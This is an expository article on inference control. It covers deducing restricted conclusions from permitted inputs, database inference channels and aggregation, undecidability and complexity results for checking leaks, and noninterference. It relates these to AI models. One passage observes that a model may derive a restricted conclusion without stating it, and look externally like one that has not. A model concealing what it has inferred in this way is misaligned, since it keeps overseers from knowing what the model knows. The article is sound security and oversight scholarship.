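# Formal limits on policing what an AI system can infer from permitted inputs

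## Permitted inputs, restricted conclusions and the terms of the problem

Inference control is the branch of computer security that deals with secrets people can work out from information they are allowed to see. Even when a file is restricted, readers may be able to deduce its contents from unrestricted files, so the owner has to judge each release by what readers could deduce from it. Researchers developed the subject largely for census tables and military databases, where a person at a terminal drew the conclusions. The same problem arises with AI models, which read enormous amounts of permitted material and combine it without help. A developer may want a model to read freely but never reach certain conclusions.

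*An Equational Logic Based Approach to the Security Problem against Inference Attacks* (Ishihara, Morita and colleagues, 2006) gives a small example. A company database offers three queries: computer(x) returns the machine that employee x uses, location(h) returns the room where machine h stands, and office(x) returns the room that employee x occupies. The programmer defined office(x) as location(computer(x)), on the principle that a person's office is the room where their computer stands. The layout of the network is top secret, so a certain user may run computer and office but not location. The user asks for John's computer and gets mars, then asks for John's office and gets A626. If the user knows how office is defined, they can infer that location(computer(John)) = A626 and therefore that location(mars) = A626, which the database never displayed.

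The two answers are *permitted inputs*, meaning anything the reasoner may read. For an AI system, that means both the training data and whatever the system reads in use. The definition of office is part of the user's *background knowledge*, the facts and rules a reasoner holds apart from the inputs someone is policing. The position of mars is the *restricted conclusion*. It is *derivable* because it follows from the permitted inputs and the background knowledge by the stated rules of inference, whether or not anyone has derived it.

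### Four rules that sound alike

An owner who wants the position of mars kept secret could have any of these rules in mind:

1. Not shown: no permitted query returns the position of mars.
2. Not derivable: the position of mars does not follow from the permitted inputs and the background knowledge, however long anyone reasons.
3. Not derived: this particular reasoner, with the time and skill it has, does not in fact arrive at the position of mars.
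4. Not stated: the reasoner does not tell anyone where mars is, whatever it has worked out.

The company's settings satisfy "not shown" but violate "not derivable". They also satisfy "not derived" as long as the user doesn't combine the two answers, though the user could still do so later. A user who has worked out the restricted conclusion but doesn't say it complies with "not stated", and can still walk to A626 and unplug the machine.

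"Not derivable" is the strongest of the four. It rules out showing the secret, since anything shown can trivially be derived, and apart from lucky guesses it also rules out deriving and stating the secret. Ishihara and colleagues adopt a strict form, in which a query is secure against a user only if no possible contents of the database would let that user infer the query's result for any object. A query can therefore be insecure even if the current data don't allow such an inference. No algorithm can test in general whether a query is secure in this sense.

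"Not derived" is a different sort of claim, because it describes a reasoner. The claim may be false for a better reasoner given the same inputs.

An AI developer might mean any of the four, and the usual measures target different ones. Removing documents from a training set enforces "not shown", usually in the hope of achieving "not derived". Training a model to refuse certain questions achieves "not stated" at most. Telling a model not to infer a customer's illness from their purchases literally requires "not derived", though the developer may be content if the model never mentions the illness or acts on it. Only "not derivable" would still hold if the model were replaced by a more capable one with the same background knowledge. It is also the hardest rule for a developer to establish, because nobody has a list of what a broadly trained model knows.

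The database case also differs in that the user is both the one who reasons and the one who must not know. With an AI model, these roles can be separate. The model may reach a conclusion that its users never see, and from the outside it can look exactly like a model that has not reached that conclusion.

### Access, flow and inference controls

Security engineers use different controls for different ways of losing a secret, as Denning (1982) explains in *Cryptography and Data Security*. Browsing means searching memory or storage for information one has no right to see. Access control prevents this by settling who may read which item. Leakage occurs when a process with a legitimate right to data passes it on, as a compiler might by copying the proprietary program it is compiling. Information-flow control addresses leakage by labelling data according to sensitivity or trust and restricting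 where the data, and anything computed from it, may go. Inference can reveal a secret without unauthorized access or a program that leaks data. In Denning's example, Smith is the only member of a physics department without a doctorate, and the database releases only average salaries. If the department's ten members average $50,000 and the nine with doctorates average $51,000, the ten salaries total $500,000 and the nine total $459,000, so Smith earns $41,000.

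Denning uses the term inference control only for protecting statistics like these. In the wider sense, it means deciding what to release so that restricted conclusions cannot be derived from it, whatever form the release takes.

Access control cannot replace the other two. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that it does not restrict what a program does with data after reading them. To protect a file by access control alone, an administrator would have to admit only programs that will not leak its contents, and identifying those programs is the task of information-flow control. The standard goal of information-flow control is noninterference, under which changing the secret never changes what an observer sees.

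Flow control and inference control are easier to confuse, but the running example shows how they differ. The office query calls the location query internally, so a system that labelled every location as secret and carried the label through each computation would also mark the answer A626 as secret and withhold it. This would block the deduction, but the system would also be refusing to tell people where John sits. Now suppose the personnel department typed the office numbers into its own table. No computation links that table to the secret locations, so A626 has no label and the user receives it. Anyone who knows that people keep their computers in their offices can still deduce that mars is in A626.

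Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues distinguish inference from covert channels in *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey of database inference that the US National Computer Security Center issued in 1996. A covert channel is a hidden means of signalling from a secret part of a system to a public one, so it needs the secret to be present and something on the secret side to send it. An inference uses only data of low classification and gives the same result even if the secret was never in the database.

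### Inference channels, aggregation and outside knowledge

Strict deduction, as in the example about mars, is only one way that low data can reveal high data. Ashby and colleagues adopt a scheme from SRI, a research institute in California, that distinguishes three kinds of inference channel. A *deductive* channel exists when the high fact can be formally proved from the low ones. An *abductive* channel exists when the proof has a gap that a plausible low-level assumption would close. A *probabilistic* channel exists when the likelihood of an unauthorised inference exceeds a limit that someone has set as acceptable.

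The position of mars leaks through a deductive channel. Ishihara and colleagues get an abductive channel in a second version of their example by reversing the permissions. The user may now ask where machines stand and where people sit, but not who uses which machine. Knowing that location(mars) = A626 and office(John) = A626 does not prove that John uses mars, because another machine, say neptune, might stand in the same room and be John's. If the user learns that A626 holds no machine except mars, it follows that he does. A user who knows only that nine offices in ten hold a single machine cannot prove that John uses mars, but has good reason to guess it. Whether this amounts to a probabilistic channel depends on how much confidence the owner will tolerate.

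Abductive channels are hard for a database owner to deal with because the missing premise is often something an ordinary employee knows but no table contains. Ashby and colleagues list other ways people draw inferences: induction from examples, analogy, rules of thumb, associations between the meanings of terms, statistical comparison, and inferring that a thing exists because a record mentions it. Woodall and Brereton (2010), in *A systematic literature review of inference strategies*, searched the published research for methods of inferring secrets from accessible data and found 127 in 63 sources.

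Aggregation, a related problem, arises when a collection deserves a higher classification than any item in it. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Ashby and colleagues distinguish aggregates of many items of one kind, such as the telephone book, from associations between different items, such as a name and a salary that are sensitive only when joined. A database designer can handle the association by putting names and salaries in separate tables and classifying the table that links them. Ashby and colleagues knew of no effective mechanism for the telephone book, and they report that some researchers thought such policies fundamentally unsound.

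One difficulty is that the owner of the telephone book has not said what the secret is. It might be the size of the staff, the strength of each department or the identity of a few special employees, and the number of pages that could safely be released depends on which it is. Aggregation policies are usually meant to prevent an inference. Reports of one or two broken circuits in a network are of little use to a saboteur, but the full list may reveal that the network now depends on a single link. Classifying every report would stop the repair crews from working, so the owner classifies the list and hopes that nobody compiles it. An outsider may also infer the same secret from other information. Ashby and colleagues ask whether someone denied the list of an army's combat units could estimate its fighting strength from its communications units instead.

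What an observer can infer depends on what they already know. Many researchers have kept the problem manageable with a *closed-world assumption*, under which they consider only inferences whose premises and conclusion are both represented in the database. (In logic programming, the phrase instead means that whatever a database does not list as true is false.) An analyst who makes this assumption must account for stored values, table names, constraints, statistics, and records that appear or vanish, but not for expertise in the field, common knowledge or common sense. Ashby and colleagues expect a real adversary to draw on all three.

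Ishihara and colleagues similarly assume that the user knows only the results and definitions of the permitted queries and reasons only by the elementary laws of equality, such as replacing equals by equals. The database hides its list of machines to keep the user from ruling out neptune. This precaution is reasonable within the database, but it doesn't affect what a colleague can learn by walking past A626 and seeing one computer on the desk. A language model trained on much of the public internet is much more like that colleague than like the idealised user.

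### What an algorithm can decide, and at what cost

Even in a closed world, someone has to check whether a restricted conclusion is derivable. Two bodies of theory describe the limits on automating this check. Computability theory covers what computers can decide at all, and complexity theory covers how long they take.

An *algorithm* is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can carry out without judgement. A yes-or-no problem is *decidable* if some algorithm stops with the correct answer on every instance of it, and *undecidable* if no algorithm does. Both terms describe the whole set of instances, so particular instances of an undecidable problem may still be very easy.

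The best-known undecidable problem is the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. Suppose a program H always gave the correct answer. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it does not. H is wrong about D, so no program can be correct in every case. Running a program for long enough will reveal that it stops, if it does, but no amount of waiting can establish that it never will.

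*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the result to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property. It is undecidable, for example, whether a program will print the word "mars" on some input. The theorem does not cover questions about the text of a program, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines.

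There are two common ways to handle an undecidable question like this. One is to restrict the programs or databases to a form simple enough to make the question decidable. The other is to use a *sound check*, which never passes an unsafe case but may reject safe ones. A check that rejects everything is sound but useless, so a sound check is more useful the more safe cases it passes.

Undecidability also requires unbounded memory. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, and in principle one could try them all. For such systems the obstacle is the number of steps required, and complexity theory studies how that number grows with the length n of the input. *Polynomial time* means growth no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and theorists treat it as a rough stand-in for "feasible". In the table, p(n) stands for any polynomial.

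| Class | What puts a problem in the class | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers in polynomial time | Does a road network connect two given towns? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time | Does some setting of the variables make a given logical formula true? |
| coNP | Every "no" has such a proof | Is the formula true under every setting? |
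| PP | The answer is "yes" exactly when more than half of the candidate proofs pass a polynomial-time check | Do more than half of the settings make the formula true? |
| EXPTIME | An algorithm answers within 2^p(n) steps | Can White force a win from a given position, in chess on an n-by-n board? |
| 2EXPTIME | An algorithm answers within 2^(2^p(n)) steps | Can any controller meet a given specification in temporal logic, whatever its surroundings do? |

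Checking a claim that something never happens tends to be a coNP problem. One counterexample refutes the claim, but a true claim may have no short proof. PP is harder than it looks because no single case settles the answer, and the obvious method has to count the good and bad cases. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently, which makes it one of the hardest in the class.

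On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, with n = 60, an algorithm that needs n² steps finishes in a few millionths of a second, and one that needs 2^n steps takes about 36 years. The doubly exponential 2^(2^n) exceeds the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe when n is only 9. These are worst cases. Finding values that make a logical formula true is the standard NP-complete problem, but programs can often do it for formulas with many thousands of variables when the formulas come from engineering practice.

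Even the worst-case hardness of NP, coNP and PP is a conjecture, because nobody has published a proof that any of the three contains a problem outside P. Maier (2026) recounts in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers believe P and NP differ, but the question has been open since 1971. In late November 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished AI results in mathematics and the danger to encryption if an AI solved the problem. A proof that P equals NP would mean that coNP problems can also be solved in polynomial time. EXPTIME-complete problems would still require more than polynomial time, because mathematicians have known since the 1960s that exponential time solves problems that polynomial time cannot.

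## Can the restricted conclusion be deduced from what is permitted?

An owner who adopts the rule "not derivable" has to determine, before each release, whether a restricted statement S follows logically from the permitted facts and background rules together.

Logicians define "follows" in two ways. S is *provable* if a finite number of inference steps leads from the given facts and rules to S. S is *entailed* if it is true in every possible state of affairs in which the facts and rules hold. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that the two definitions agree for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". Entailment is easier to use for showing that S does not follow, because this only requires finding one possible state of affairs in which the facts and rules hold but S is false.

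Thuraisingham (1987), in *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines*, based a security policy on provability. Before giving an answer, the system combines it with everything already released at the user's clearance level. A violation occurs if a finite chain of inference steps leads from this combined information to a statement classified above that level. The policy also counts whatever the user has learned from the outside world. The proposed design stores that knowledge in the rule base as logical formulas, so the system can account only for outside knowledge that someone has written down.

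### An undecidability proof

No algorithm can decide for every set of facts and rules whether S follows. The proof turns a computer program into a set of rules.

A *counter machine* is a very simple computer with two counters, x and y, and a numbered list of instructions. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a counter and jumps to a stated line. The other kind checks whether a counter is zero. If it is, the machine jumps to one line, and otherwise it subtracts 1 from the counter and jumps to another. The machine stops if it reaches a line marked "halt". Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that two counters are enough to imitate any program, so the halting problem is undecidable for these machines too.

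Let At(i, x, y) mean that the machine at some point reaches line i with the counters at x and y. The machine translates into facts and rules as follows:

- The only permitted fact is At(1, 0, 0), the starting position.
- The instruction "line 3: add 1 to x and go to line 4" becomes the rule "if At(3, x, y), then At(4, x+1, y)".
- The instruction "line 4: if y is zero go to line 7, otherwise subtract 1 from y and go to line 2" becomes two rules, "if At(4, x, 0), then At(7, x, 0)" and "if At(4, x, y+1), then At(2, x, y)".
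- If line 9 is the halting line, the last rule is "if At(9, x, y), then S".

If the machine halts, applying the rules in the order of its run gives At(9, x, y) for some x and y, and the last rule then gives S. If the machine never halts, let At(i, x, y) be true for exactly the positions it reaches, and let S be false. The starting fact and every instruction rule hold, and the last rule holds because its condition is never met. All the premises are therefore true while S is false, so S does not follow from them. Since S is derivable exactly when the machine halts, an algorithm that always decided derivability would solve the halting problem.

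S can be any statement, such as the position of Mars in the running example. Each rule has a single condition and looks harmless on its own. Database rules seldom contain terms like "x+1", but they can get the same power from claims that something exists. If every employee has a manager and every manager is an employee, the rules can introduce a new unnamed person at each step, and a long computation needs only such a supply of new objects to record its steps.

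### Confirming a leak and confirming safety

An owner can still search for leaks even when derivability is undecidable. A program can generate all proofs in order of length and stop when it finds one that ends in S. It will eventually find a proof if S is derivable. Otherwise it runs forever, and the owner never learns from the search whether a proof is still to come.

When inference means provability, a search for proofs can confirm every leak, but no general method can confirm safety in every case where S does not follow, which is what the owner wants before a release. Suppose such a method existed. The owner could run it alongside the search for proofs, and one of the two would always stop with the right answer. Together they would decide an undecidable problem, which is impossible.

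The asymmetry reverses if we assume the reader also knows the database is finite and count S as inferred only when it is true in every finite database that fits what the reader knows. A program can then confirm that S is safe by checking finite databases one by one until it finds one that fits what the reader knows and where S is false. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no general search can confirm every leak under this definition.

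Bhavani Thuraisingham presented an undecidability theorem for database inference at a workshop in Franconia, New Hampshire, in June 1990. The theorem, as Sandhu (1991) summarised it in *Report on the Computer Security Foundations Workshop III*, is that no algorithm decides whether a database is insecure. Sandhu added that this "of course is no surprise" and that one could prove it in any number of ways. The counter machine shows why, since any rule language that can describe a computer inherits the halting problem. Sandhu saw more value in Thuraisingham's link to degrees of unsolvability, which rank undecidable problems. In this ranking, A stands no higher than B if a machine able to look up answers to B could solve A.

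### A user who reasons only with equalities

The security problem can be undecidable even when the user has very weak powers of reasoning. Ishihara and colleagues proved this for a database user who can apply only the laws of equality. Their proof relies on a puzzle that Emil Post devised in 1946. The solver gets a numbered list of pairs of strings, for example (101, 1), (00, 100) and (11, 011), and must choose a sequence of pairs, starting with pair 1, so that joining the left-hand strings gives the same result as joining the right-hand strings. Here the sequence 1, 3, 2 works, because 101·11·00 and 1·011·100 both give 1011100. No algorithm can tell for every list whether a solution exists.

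Ishihara and colleagues turned each list of pairs into a database design. A chain of objects in the database encodes a sequence of pair numbers followed by a string. One method follows the chain and returns an "ok" object if the left-hand strings of those pairs make up that string, and a second does the same with the right-hand strings. The user may run a final method only on two "ok" objects, and can therefore learn that method's result in some database exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

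For any single database, this user's deductions start from a finite list of equalities, and a program can work out everything that follows from them. The difficulty arises because the query must be secure whatever the database contains.

Their answer was a sound check that works with classes of objects instead of individual objects. Where the user would reason about John and mars, the check uses "an employee" and "a host". For each method, it first computes a set of classes that is certain to include every class the method could return. It then applies the user's rules of deduction to the classes. If no class-level deduction reaches the result of the query, no user can deduce the result in any database. The check always finishes, since every step shortens the expression. It correctly clears the reversed version of the running example, where the secret is who uses which machine.

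The check can raise false alarms when its estimate of the classes is too broad. In one example, a user may look up which computer any ordinary employee uses, but not which one a manager uses, and an employee's supervisor is always a manager. If the estimate allows a supervisor to be an ordinary employee, the check warns that the user could find out which computer a supervisor uses, although no database permits this.

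Running time depends heavily on how many inputs the methods take and how deeply their definitions nest. If k is the largest number of inputs that any method takes and H is the depth of nesting, the bound includes the number of classes plus one, raised to the power 2k^(H+1) + 1. This exponent is 3 for methods with one input and 17 for methods with two inputs nested two deep.

A definition or query is *linear* if it uses no variable twice, as in office(x) = location(computer(x)). When every definition and the query are linear, the check is exact: a warning means that some database really does leak, so the security problem is decidable. Ishihara and colleagues proved that the problem becomes undecidable again if all the definitions are linear but the query uses one variable twice. Using an object twice lets the query compare the results of two computations, as their puzzle query does when it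 runs both string tests on the same chain.

### Learning that a statement is true, or that it is false

Most databases consist of tables, and users know general rules about the tables as well as definitions. *Inference from Visible Information and Background Knowledge* (Benedikt, Bourhis and colleagues, 2015) studies databases in which some tables are fully visible, others are hidden, and background rules connect the two.

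In their example, a medical database has a hidden table of appointments that lists the patient, the appointment number and the doctor. The owner publishes the names of all patients who have an appointment, and everyone knows how the list came about. The restricted statement is that Smith has an appointment with Dr Jones. Benedikt and colleagues separate four questions that an owner might ask about it:

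| Question | Answer for Smith and Jones |
|---|---|
| Can the user infer from this database that the statement is true? | No, because Smith's appointment could be with another doctor |
| Can the user infer from this database that it is false? | Yes, if Smith is not on the published list |
| Is there any database from which a user could infer that it is true? | No |
| Is there any database from which a user could infer that it is false? | Yes, any database without Smith on the list |

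An owner about to release a particular table needs to answer the questions for that database, while a designer who sets permissions before the data arrive needs to answer them for any database, which is the form Ishihara and colleagues chose.

All four questions are undecidable if the background rules can be arbitrary statements of the form "if these conditions hold, then something exists for which these others hold". Benedikt and colleagues made the questions decidable by requiring the rules to be *guarded*. In the simplest version, one condition of each rule must mention every object that the rule carries over into its conclusion. "If patient p has an appointment with doctor d, and d works in some building, then d keeps a file on p" is guarded, because the appointment condition mentions both p and d. "If p has been in contact with q, and q with r, then p and r belong to the same cluster"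 is not guarded, because neither condition mentions both p and r.

For a given database, the method checks whether there could be a database in which the background rules hold, the visible tables contain exactly the rows the user sees, and the restricted statement is false. If no such database is possible, the user can infer that the statement is true. To test whether the user can infer that the statement is false, the method checks whether there could be a database that meets the first two conditions and in which the statement is true.

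With guarded rules, the description belongs to a logic in which any description that fits some database also fits a finite one. Safety can therefore be confirmed as well as leaks. One program searches for a proof of the restricted statement while another searches for a finite database that refutes it, and one of them must succeed. The algorithm that Benedikt and colleagues use is more efficient than this search, but its worst-case running time is still doubly exponential. It drops to singly exponential if the rules and the statement stay fixed and only the data grow.

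There are infinitely many possible databases, but Benedikt and colleagues found that the owner often needs to test only one to learn whether any of them would let a user infer that a statement is true. In this test database, every visible table has a single row, and every entry in that row is the same value, a. If a user could infer the statement from some other database, one could replace every visible value in that database with a. Values that were equal would stay equal, so the user's deduction would still work.

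The shortcut depends on the rules containing no "or" and no names of particular values. With "or" in the rules, the problem becomes undecidable even if each rule has only one condition. The proof uses another undecidable problem, whether a given set of square tiles can cover an infinite grid so that neighbouring edges match. The visible tables contain a proposed tiling, the hidden tables contain challenges to it, and the restricted statement is true if the tiling passes every challenge. A user can infer the statement from some database exactly when a correct tiling exists. Benedikt and colleagues then showed that rules without "or" can simulate "or" if they may mention two particular values, such as 0 and 1, so the problem is undecidable for those rules too.

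### Why "true" can cost more than "false"

The simplest rules that Benedikt and colleagues consider are *inclusion dependencies*, which require values that appear in one table to appear in another. For example, every patient with an appointment must be on the patient list. With these rules, the amount of computation needed to infer that a statement is true is very different from the amount needed to infer that it is false.

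Inferring that a statement is false takes only polynomial time in the size of the data. The procedure starts with every possible hidden row built from the known values and removes those that break a rule. Removing a row may leave other rows without something they require, so the procedure repeats this pass until nothing changes. The remaining rows include every hidden row that could exist. If the restricted statement is false even with all of these rows present, the user can infer that it is false. In the medical example, the first pass removes every appointment for a patient who is not on the list, including all of Smith's if Smith is missing.

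Deciding whether a statement must be true is EXPTIME-hard, even when the rules and the statement are fixed and only the visible data vary. The added difficulty comes from the user's knowledge that the visible tables are complete. In a staffing version of an abstract example from Benedikt and colleagues, every trainee has a mentor, and every mentor appears on a published list. If the list of trainees and the list of mentors each contain only Ada, then Ada mentors herself. This would not follow if the mentor list might be missing names. With fifty mentors on the list, each trainee's mentor could be any of them, and a reasoner may have to check whether every combination leads to the restricted statement.

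Benedikt and colleagues prove the hardness by encoding a machine's instructions and memory cells in the visible tables and requiring the hidden tables to contain a record of its run. The restricted statement is that the record contains an error or ends in rejection. If the machine can accept, some hidden record makes the statement false, so the user cannot infer it. Otherwise, the statement is true in every possible case, and the user can infer it. Deciding what the user can infer is therefore equivalent to determining whether the machine can accept, and such machines can solve any problem in EXPTIME. This lower bound holds whether or not P equals NP.

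The advantage of negative inference disappears when a guarded rule may have several conditions. One can then translate any question about inferring truth into one about inferring falsehood, and both kinds of question are EXPTIME-hard in the size of the data.

### Publishing combinations of tables

Organisations often publish tables computed from several internal ones. *Reasoning about Disclosure in Data Integration in the Presence of Source Constraints* (Benedikt, Bourhis and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that publishes the opening hours of each building, the hours when each patient may have visitors, and a list of doctors with their specialties and buildings. The hospital does not publish what any patient is being treated for.

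An attacker may know two ordinary facts about hospitals: a patient in a building has a doctor there, and each patient has a doctor who specialises in their condition. Because visiting hours depend on opening hours, the attacker can locate a patient if only one building keeps the hours listed for that patient. If every doctor in that building is an oncologist, the attacker also knows the specialty of the patient's doctor. Without the two background facts, nothing in the published tables would connect patients to specialties.

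The 2019 paper measures how hard it is to decide whether any possible database would disclose the secret in this way. The table below gives the results when the background rules are inclusion dependencies, which can express the attacker's two facts. Each problem is complete for the class shown. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP and lies within EXPTIME.

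| What the owner publishes | Internal tables of any width | Limited number of columns |
|---|---|---|
| Selected columns of one table | PSPACE | NP |
| One table, possibly keeping only rows where certain columns agree | EXPTIME | NP |
| A combination of tables, one of which contains every value involved | 2EXPTIME | EXPTIME |
| Any combination of tables | 2EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME |

The hospital's visiting hours are the hardest kind of case to check, because no single internal table contains the patient, the building and the time together. Benedikt and colleagues found that checking takes only polynomial time when the owner publishes only selected columns of single tables and each background rule carries over at most one value. Such rules are common, since many tables refer to one another by a single identification number. Even specialists can easily misjudge how hard a case is. A 2016 paper by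 several of the same researchers placed the case of one filtered table in PSPACE, but the 2019 paper showed that it is EXPTIME-hard.

An owner can also learn from a check that a design leaks when no better design exists. *Balancing expressiveness and inexpressiveness in view design* (Benedikt, Bourhis and colleagues, 2020) describes one agency that holds patients' treatments and another that holds their ages, both identifying patients by insurance number. The agencies want researchers to be able to relate treatment to age, and each has to decide on its own what to publish. One can publish insurance numbers with treatments and the other insurance numbers with ages, but then anyone can see which patient had which treatment. Benedikt and colleagues proved that no deterministic way of publishing reveals less while still giving exact answers. Scrambling the insurance numbers does not help under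 their assumptions, because the reader is taken to know the scrambling method and have unlimited computing power.

### Repairing a leak at the least cost

A leak can be easy to find but hard to repair well. *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Ozsoyoglu, 1991) describes a company where employees of the same rank earn the same salary. Ranks are secret and salaries are top secret. Employees with secret clearance know their own rank and salary, so they can work out the salary of everyone else at that rank.

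Here, rank determines salary, and a database may contain many such dependencies. Su and Ozsoyoglu show that checking them is simple. A dependency is safe if at least one of the determining columns is classified at least as highly as the column they determine. If every listed dependency passes this test, so does every dependency that follows from the list, so there is no need to check the derived ones, which can be exponentially many.

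If a dependency fails, the owner has to raise the classification of some column, since lowering one would reveal data. The company could make ranks top secret. When several columns jointly determine a secret, raising any one is enough, and one column may belong to several dependencies. The owner wants to choose the columns so that users lose as little as possible. Su and Ozsoyoglu gave each column a weight for its usefulness at each level and proved that deciding whether a repair exists within a given loss is NP-complete. Their proof uses the *hitting set* problem, which is to decide whether a small set of items can include at least one member of every group in a collection.

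Their standard of safety is also narrow. In another of their examples, a student's course grades determine the grade average, which is top secret. Raising the classification of one course would satisfy the test. But if the student took thirty courses of equal weight, with grades from 0 to 4, the other twenty-nine grades would still determine the average to within 4/30, or about 0.13. A reader could no longer derive the exact average but would know it well enough for most purposes.

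### The objection that real systems are finite

Undecidability may seem irrelevant to someone protecting a real database. Real computers and databases are finite, so a program could in principle settle any question about them by trying every case.

Real databases and computers are finite, but trying every case is rarely practical. A hospital with 100 patients and 10 doctors has 1,000 possible patient-doctor pairs, so a hidden table of who sees whom could have 2^1000 different contents, more than 10^300. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^(8 billion) possible states. The EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME results for databases already apply to finite ones, so finiteness does not reduce that complexity.

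Ishihara and colleagues consider only finite databases, but their problem is still undecidable because a design has to be safe for all of them, and there is no limit on their size. An owner could make the problem decidable by setting a maximum size, but checking a design might still involve an enormous number of cases. Limiting the length of the proofs that a reasoner can find has a similar effect, as does limiting the length of the outputs that a guard has to check. A guard here is a program that passes or blocks each output, and is unrelated to guarded rules.

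A better objection is that the worst cases may be rare. The databases in the hardness proofs contain encoded computers and tables of forbidden symbol combinations, which hospital databases do not. The EXPTIME-hardness proof for inferring truth also needs a table with three columns, and Benedikt and colleagues do not know whether the result holds for tables with two. After proving their problem NP-complete, Su and Ozsoyoglu wrote an exact algorithm for it, arguing that the numbers of dependencies and columns are "presumably, not large in most applications". The algorithm picks one column to raise for each faulty dependency and compares the combinations, abandoning any that already lose more than the best repair so far. With three columns per dependency, ten dependencies give at most 59,049 combinations, which a computer can check easily, but forty can give more than 10^19.

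For a closed system with a few dozen rules, an exact check will probably finish in many cases. The theorems don't show how often hard cases arise in practice, but an owner can find out by running the check on their own database. If the check hasn't finished by a set deadline, the owner can treat the release as unsafe. This keeps the check sound, but it blocks some safe releases in hard cases.

### What a policy-maker has to give up

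Every decidable case in this section depends on restricting the rules, and the restrictions exclude things that people know. Guarded rules cannot express that a contact of a contact belongs to the same cluster, or that a superior's superior is also a superior. The shortcut of testing a single database fails if the rules contain "or" or name particular values, so a designer who relies on it has to leave out "every patient on ward 6 has measles or mumps", which contains "or" and names a particular ward.

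If the check leaves out a rule that the reader knows, it may pass a release from which that reader can derive the restricted conclusion. It is safer to replace the rule with a stronger one that the check can handle. For a particular database, the owner could replace "measles or mumps" with "measles and mumps". Anything a reader could deduce from the original rule also follows from the stronger one, so the replacement doesn't cause the check to miss any leaks. However, the check will raise more false alarms, so the owner will withhold more than necessary.

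The policy-maker also has to give up on covering open-ended background knowledge. Thuraisingham's 1987 policy covers anything a user has learned from the outside world, but an algorithm needs a finite list of rules as input. Ishihara and colleagues concede that nobody can formalise an attacker's whole "inference engine", so they settled for equality. In the hospital example, the publisher may never have thought of the two facts about doctors as part of the database.

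A finding of safety therefore holds only for readers who know no more than the list, because one new rule can be enough to let a reader deduce the restricted conclusion. If a developer replaces an AI model with one that learned more in training, the owner of the data has to repeat the check, even if the documents the model may read in use are the same. A finding of a leak still holds however much more the reader learns, because in ordinary logic extra knowledge never cancels a deduction.

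## Noninterference: outputs that do not depend on the secret

Checking derivability requires a list of what the reader knows. An owner can avoid making that list by requiring a system's visible output to be the same whatever the secret is, a property security researchers call *noninterference*. A reader who already has the public inputs then learns nothing about the secret from the output, no matter what else they know or how well they reason.

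Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference for computers shared by people with different security clearances. They model the computer as a machine that has a state, accepts commands from users and shows each user some output. Group A does not interfere with group B if deleting A's commands from any sequence of commands never changes the output that members of B see. For example, A might create, edit and delete a file that did not exist at the start. If A does not interfere with Bob, his requests for the file always get the reply that there is no such file. The military rule for classified data can be written as a set of these conditions, one for each security level, requiring that users at or above that level do not interfere with users below it.

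### Two small programs

A program M takes a secret input h and a public input l and produces a visible output M(h, l). Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, define M as noninterfering if M(h, l) = M(h', l) for all secrets h and h' and all public inputs l.

The following program has the property, where h and l are whole numbers:

```
x := 2 * h
if x is even then out := l else out := l + 1
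```

The program computes x from the secret and then branches on it. But twice a whole number is always even, so the output is l for every h.

Yasuoka and Terauchi use a simple login check as an example of a program that lacks the property. Here h is the password and g is a guess:

```
if h = g then out := 0 else out := 1
```

If g is 01, the output is 0 when the password is 01 and 1 when it is 10, so the output depends on the secret. Yet the program never copies h into out, because both assignments write a constant. A program could publish a whole password this way with one branch for each bit, each setting a public bit to 1 if the matching secret bit is 1 and to 0 otherwise.

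Labels that travel with the data can miss such leaks. A lecture from Inria, the French computing institute, describes a scheme that attaches a confidentiality level to every value and checks the levels at each operation. This controls explicit flows, in which a program copies a secret or computes with it. In the login check, however, the constants 0 and 1 are public, so the scheme allows the assignments. A stricter monitor could mark a variable as secret whenever the program assigns to it inside a branch on `h`. Even then, a program can leak information about `h` by setting `out` to 0 and then running `if h = 1 then out := 1`. When `h` is 0, the program skips the second assignment and `out` keeps its public label, but an observer who sees 0 still learns that `h` is not 1.

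### Why one run is not enough

A tester who sees the login check output 0 when the password is 01 cannot tell from this run whether the check leaks information about the password. A secure program that always outputs 0 would have produced the same run. The tester can detect the leak only by comparing this run with another in which the guess is the same but the password is 10 and the output is 1.

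Clarkson and Schneider (2009) built a general theory around this observation in *Hyperproperties*. A *trace property* is a condition that each run meets or breaks by itself, such as "the system never writes to the network after reading a file". A *hyperproperty* is a condition on the whole set of runs. A hyperproperty is a *k-safety property* if at most k finite runs are enough to show any violation. Noninterference is a 2-safety property for programs that always finish. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) gives transitivity (k = 3) and associativity (k = 4) as further examples. To show that a program f is not associative, a tester needs the results of four runs: f(a, b), f(b, c), f(f(a, b), c) and f(a, f(b, c)).

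If a program can run forever, an observer may learn something from getting no answer. Two finite runs cannot prove such a leak, because no finite run shows that a program will never stop. Yasuoka and Terauchi therefore consider only programs that finish. Response times can also reveal secrets, but the definition covers them only if the analyst counts them as output.

Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure information flow by self composition*, turned the comparison of two runs into a check on one. They join the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables. For the login check, the result is:

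```
if h1 = g then out1 := 0 else out1 := 1
if h2 = g then out2 := 0 else out2 := 1
assert out1 = out2
```

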